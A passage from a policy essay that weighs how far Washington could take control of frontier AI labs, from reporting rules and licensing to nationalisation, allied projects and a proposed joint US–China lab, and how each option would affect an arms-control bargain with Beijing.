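| Visibility | Requires reports on training runs, tests, computing clusters and incidents | Biden's reporting rule, which Trump revoked | That Washington knows what the labs are training |
| Conditional permission | Controls large training runs, risky releases and the publication of weights | The 18-day licence requirement for Anthropic's models | A delayed release or, with a new law, a cap on training |
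| Operational integration | Develops classified models with the labs and directs chips and power to them | Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA | Little more than before |
| Ownership | Buys or seizes a lab | None | Any limit on that lab |

The Cairo Review names four things that could move Washington further along this path: a model whose abilities are widely recognised as dangerous, a large training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, though the article considers this an early sign of contingency planning.

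The most useful step for a bargain with China is conditional permission, which lets a government refuse a training run or a release. A government with that power can keep most of the promises that Trump or Xi might make. Integrating the companies into state operations could even make those promises harder to keep, because the armed forces would come to depend on the next model.

Part-ownership might have a similar effect. In June, Trump showed interest in government stakes in the leading labs, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give the Treasury a reason to want the lab to grow, but it wouldn't let the government stop a training run.

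### One national project on each side

Full state control would bring AI closest to the nuclear case. If each country had a single state project, Trump and Xi would each be limiting something they ran, as Nixon and Brezhnev did. No American lab could gain customers by testing less than its rivals, and neither president could blame a breach on a private company.

A US takeover of the companies would be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone would cost more than a quarter of annual federal spending at the $2 trillion valuation in its leaked prospectus. The Cairo Review says a takeover would also raise questions of liability, patents and antitrust that courts could not resolve quickly. The government would also have to stop engineers from leaving to found new labs, or the number of companies would soon rise again.

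A state project would concentrate a lot of power in one place. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company with other customers. The head of a government lab would have to obey or resign. Bremmer has grown more worried about such concentration since 2023, when he thought governments might have too little control over technology companies. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question* introduces his later essay on what he calls the "frightening fusion" of the two.

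Secrecy around state projects would make an agreement harder to check. At present, Chinese officials can learn roughly how capable American AI is by reading what the companies publish or paying for a subscription, and Americans can download the best Chinese models. State projects might release much less, and an employee who reported a breach could go to prison for revealing military secrets.

Research might also slow down, because a state lab could lose its best researchers. The Cairo Review makes this argument about China, and it probably applies to the United States too. Slower research isn't obviously a drawback if the purpose of the agreement is to slow AI development. But each government would worry that only its own project had slowed, and might be tempted to cheat to catch up.

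Merging labs could also do little to reduce the risk of disaster if it made the two countries more hostile to each other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is known, two teams are almost as likely to cause a disaster as five teams that hate losing half as much.

### A project with allies

Belfield (2024) proposes, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that the United States share a project with its allies and the companies. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. An international agency would check each country's regulation of AI, and countries that failed the check could not import the best chips.

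Belfield expects training to become too expensive for almost anyone else. Based on 2024 trends, he thought the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed the need for such huge data centres.

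This partnership would help cover the suppliers and smaller developers that a US–China bargain might miss. The Netherlands would have less reason to resist American rules for ASML if it had helped write them, and France might accept limits on Mistral in return for a share of the project.

The plan's weakness is that it leaves agreements with adversaries until last. Belfield thinks a shared project would be less adversarial than one run by a single country or by big technology companies, but China might disagree. The Soviet Union agreed to the non-proliferation treaty only after the United States had given up the planned NATO nuclear fleet. If the United States built an allied project first and approached China afterwards, the project might by then be the main obstacle to an agreement.

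### A joint American and Chinese lab

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a lab that would include China from the beginning. They argue that limits modeled on nuclear arms control can't work for AI, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and a great deal of wealth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals. They also argue that a race could end in war, because a government that was falling behind might attack before its rival's lead became permanent.

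Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country in the lead could share its best model with the other. If it always did, neither could gain a decisive advantage. But each might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments would fund until it was the best in the world. Each country would receive its own version of every model, and the two would divide the computing power for running them roughly equally.

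The equal division is probably the hardest part to imagine, since many members of Congress object even to selling China a second-tier chip. If the two countries pooled all their AI computing power and split it evenly, each would have about 41 per cent of the world's total, and the United States would give up more than two fifths of what it has now.

Other companies such as Anthropic, Google and Moonshot would still compete with the joint lab, and if one of them overtook it, the arrangement would no longer reassure anybody. The two governments would have to hold those companies back or absorb them, which would take the same control over private labs as an ordinary cap. They would also still have to look for secret projects, which could now use everything the joint lab's researchers had learned.

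The argument against limits is also too broad. It works against a permanent halt to AI, but not against a ban on publishing models that can break into power stations, which would not deprive anyone of new medicines. A smaller joint institute that studied how to test models for hacking or loss of control would avoid most of these problems. It might give each side some confidence in the other's tests without either having to share its chips.

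### How would consolidation look from the other capital?

Steps that make labs easier to control could look threatening abroad. The Cairo Review considers this the biggest danger of soft nationalisation. American analysts often treat China's influence over its labs as proof that the state effectively owns them. Chinese analysts can point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, to models on classified American networks, and to lab leaders who compare AI with nuclear weapons. Both sides have some basis for their suspicions, but each tends to overlook the other's commercial reasons.

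The nuclear comparison can do harm, because a government that believes AI is like the bomb will want to control it the same way. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the comparison because, he says, he recommends his chips to his family and "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". But he has a commercial interest in selling those chips, and they can also be used to train a model that finds weaknesses in another country's networks.

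Washington could reduce the suspicion by explaining its controls to Beijing as it introduced them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an American-led AI body that might include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Cairo Review proposes a narrow agenda for such talks, including notice before the release of high-risk models, the security of model weights, and incident reporting.

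The form of control also affects how much Beijing can verify. If Congress passed a licensing law, Chinese officials could read what it required of American labs and ask for evidence that Washington was enforcing it. A classified national project might give the president more power over the labs, but Beijing would have to guess whether he was using that power to keep the agreement or to prepare for a conflict.
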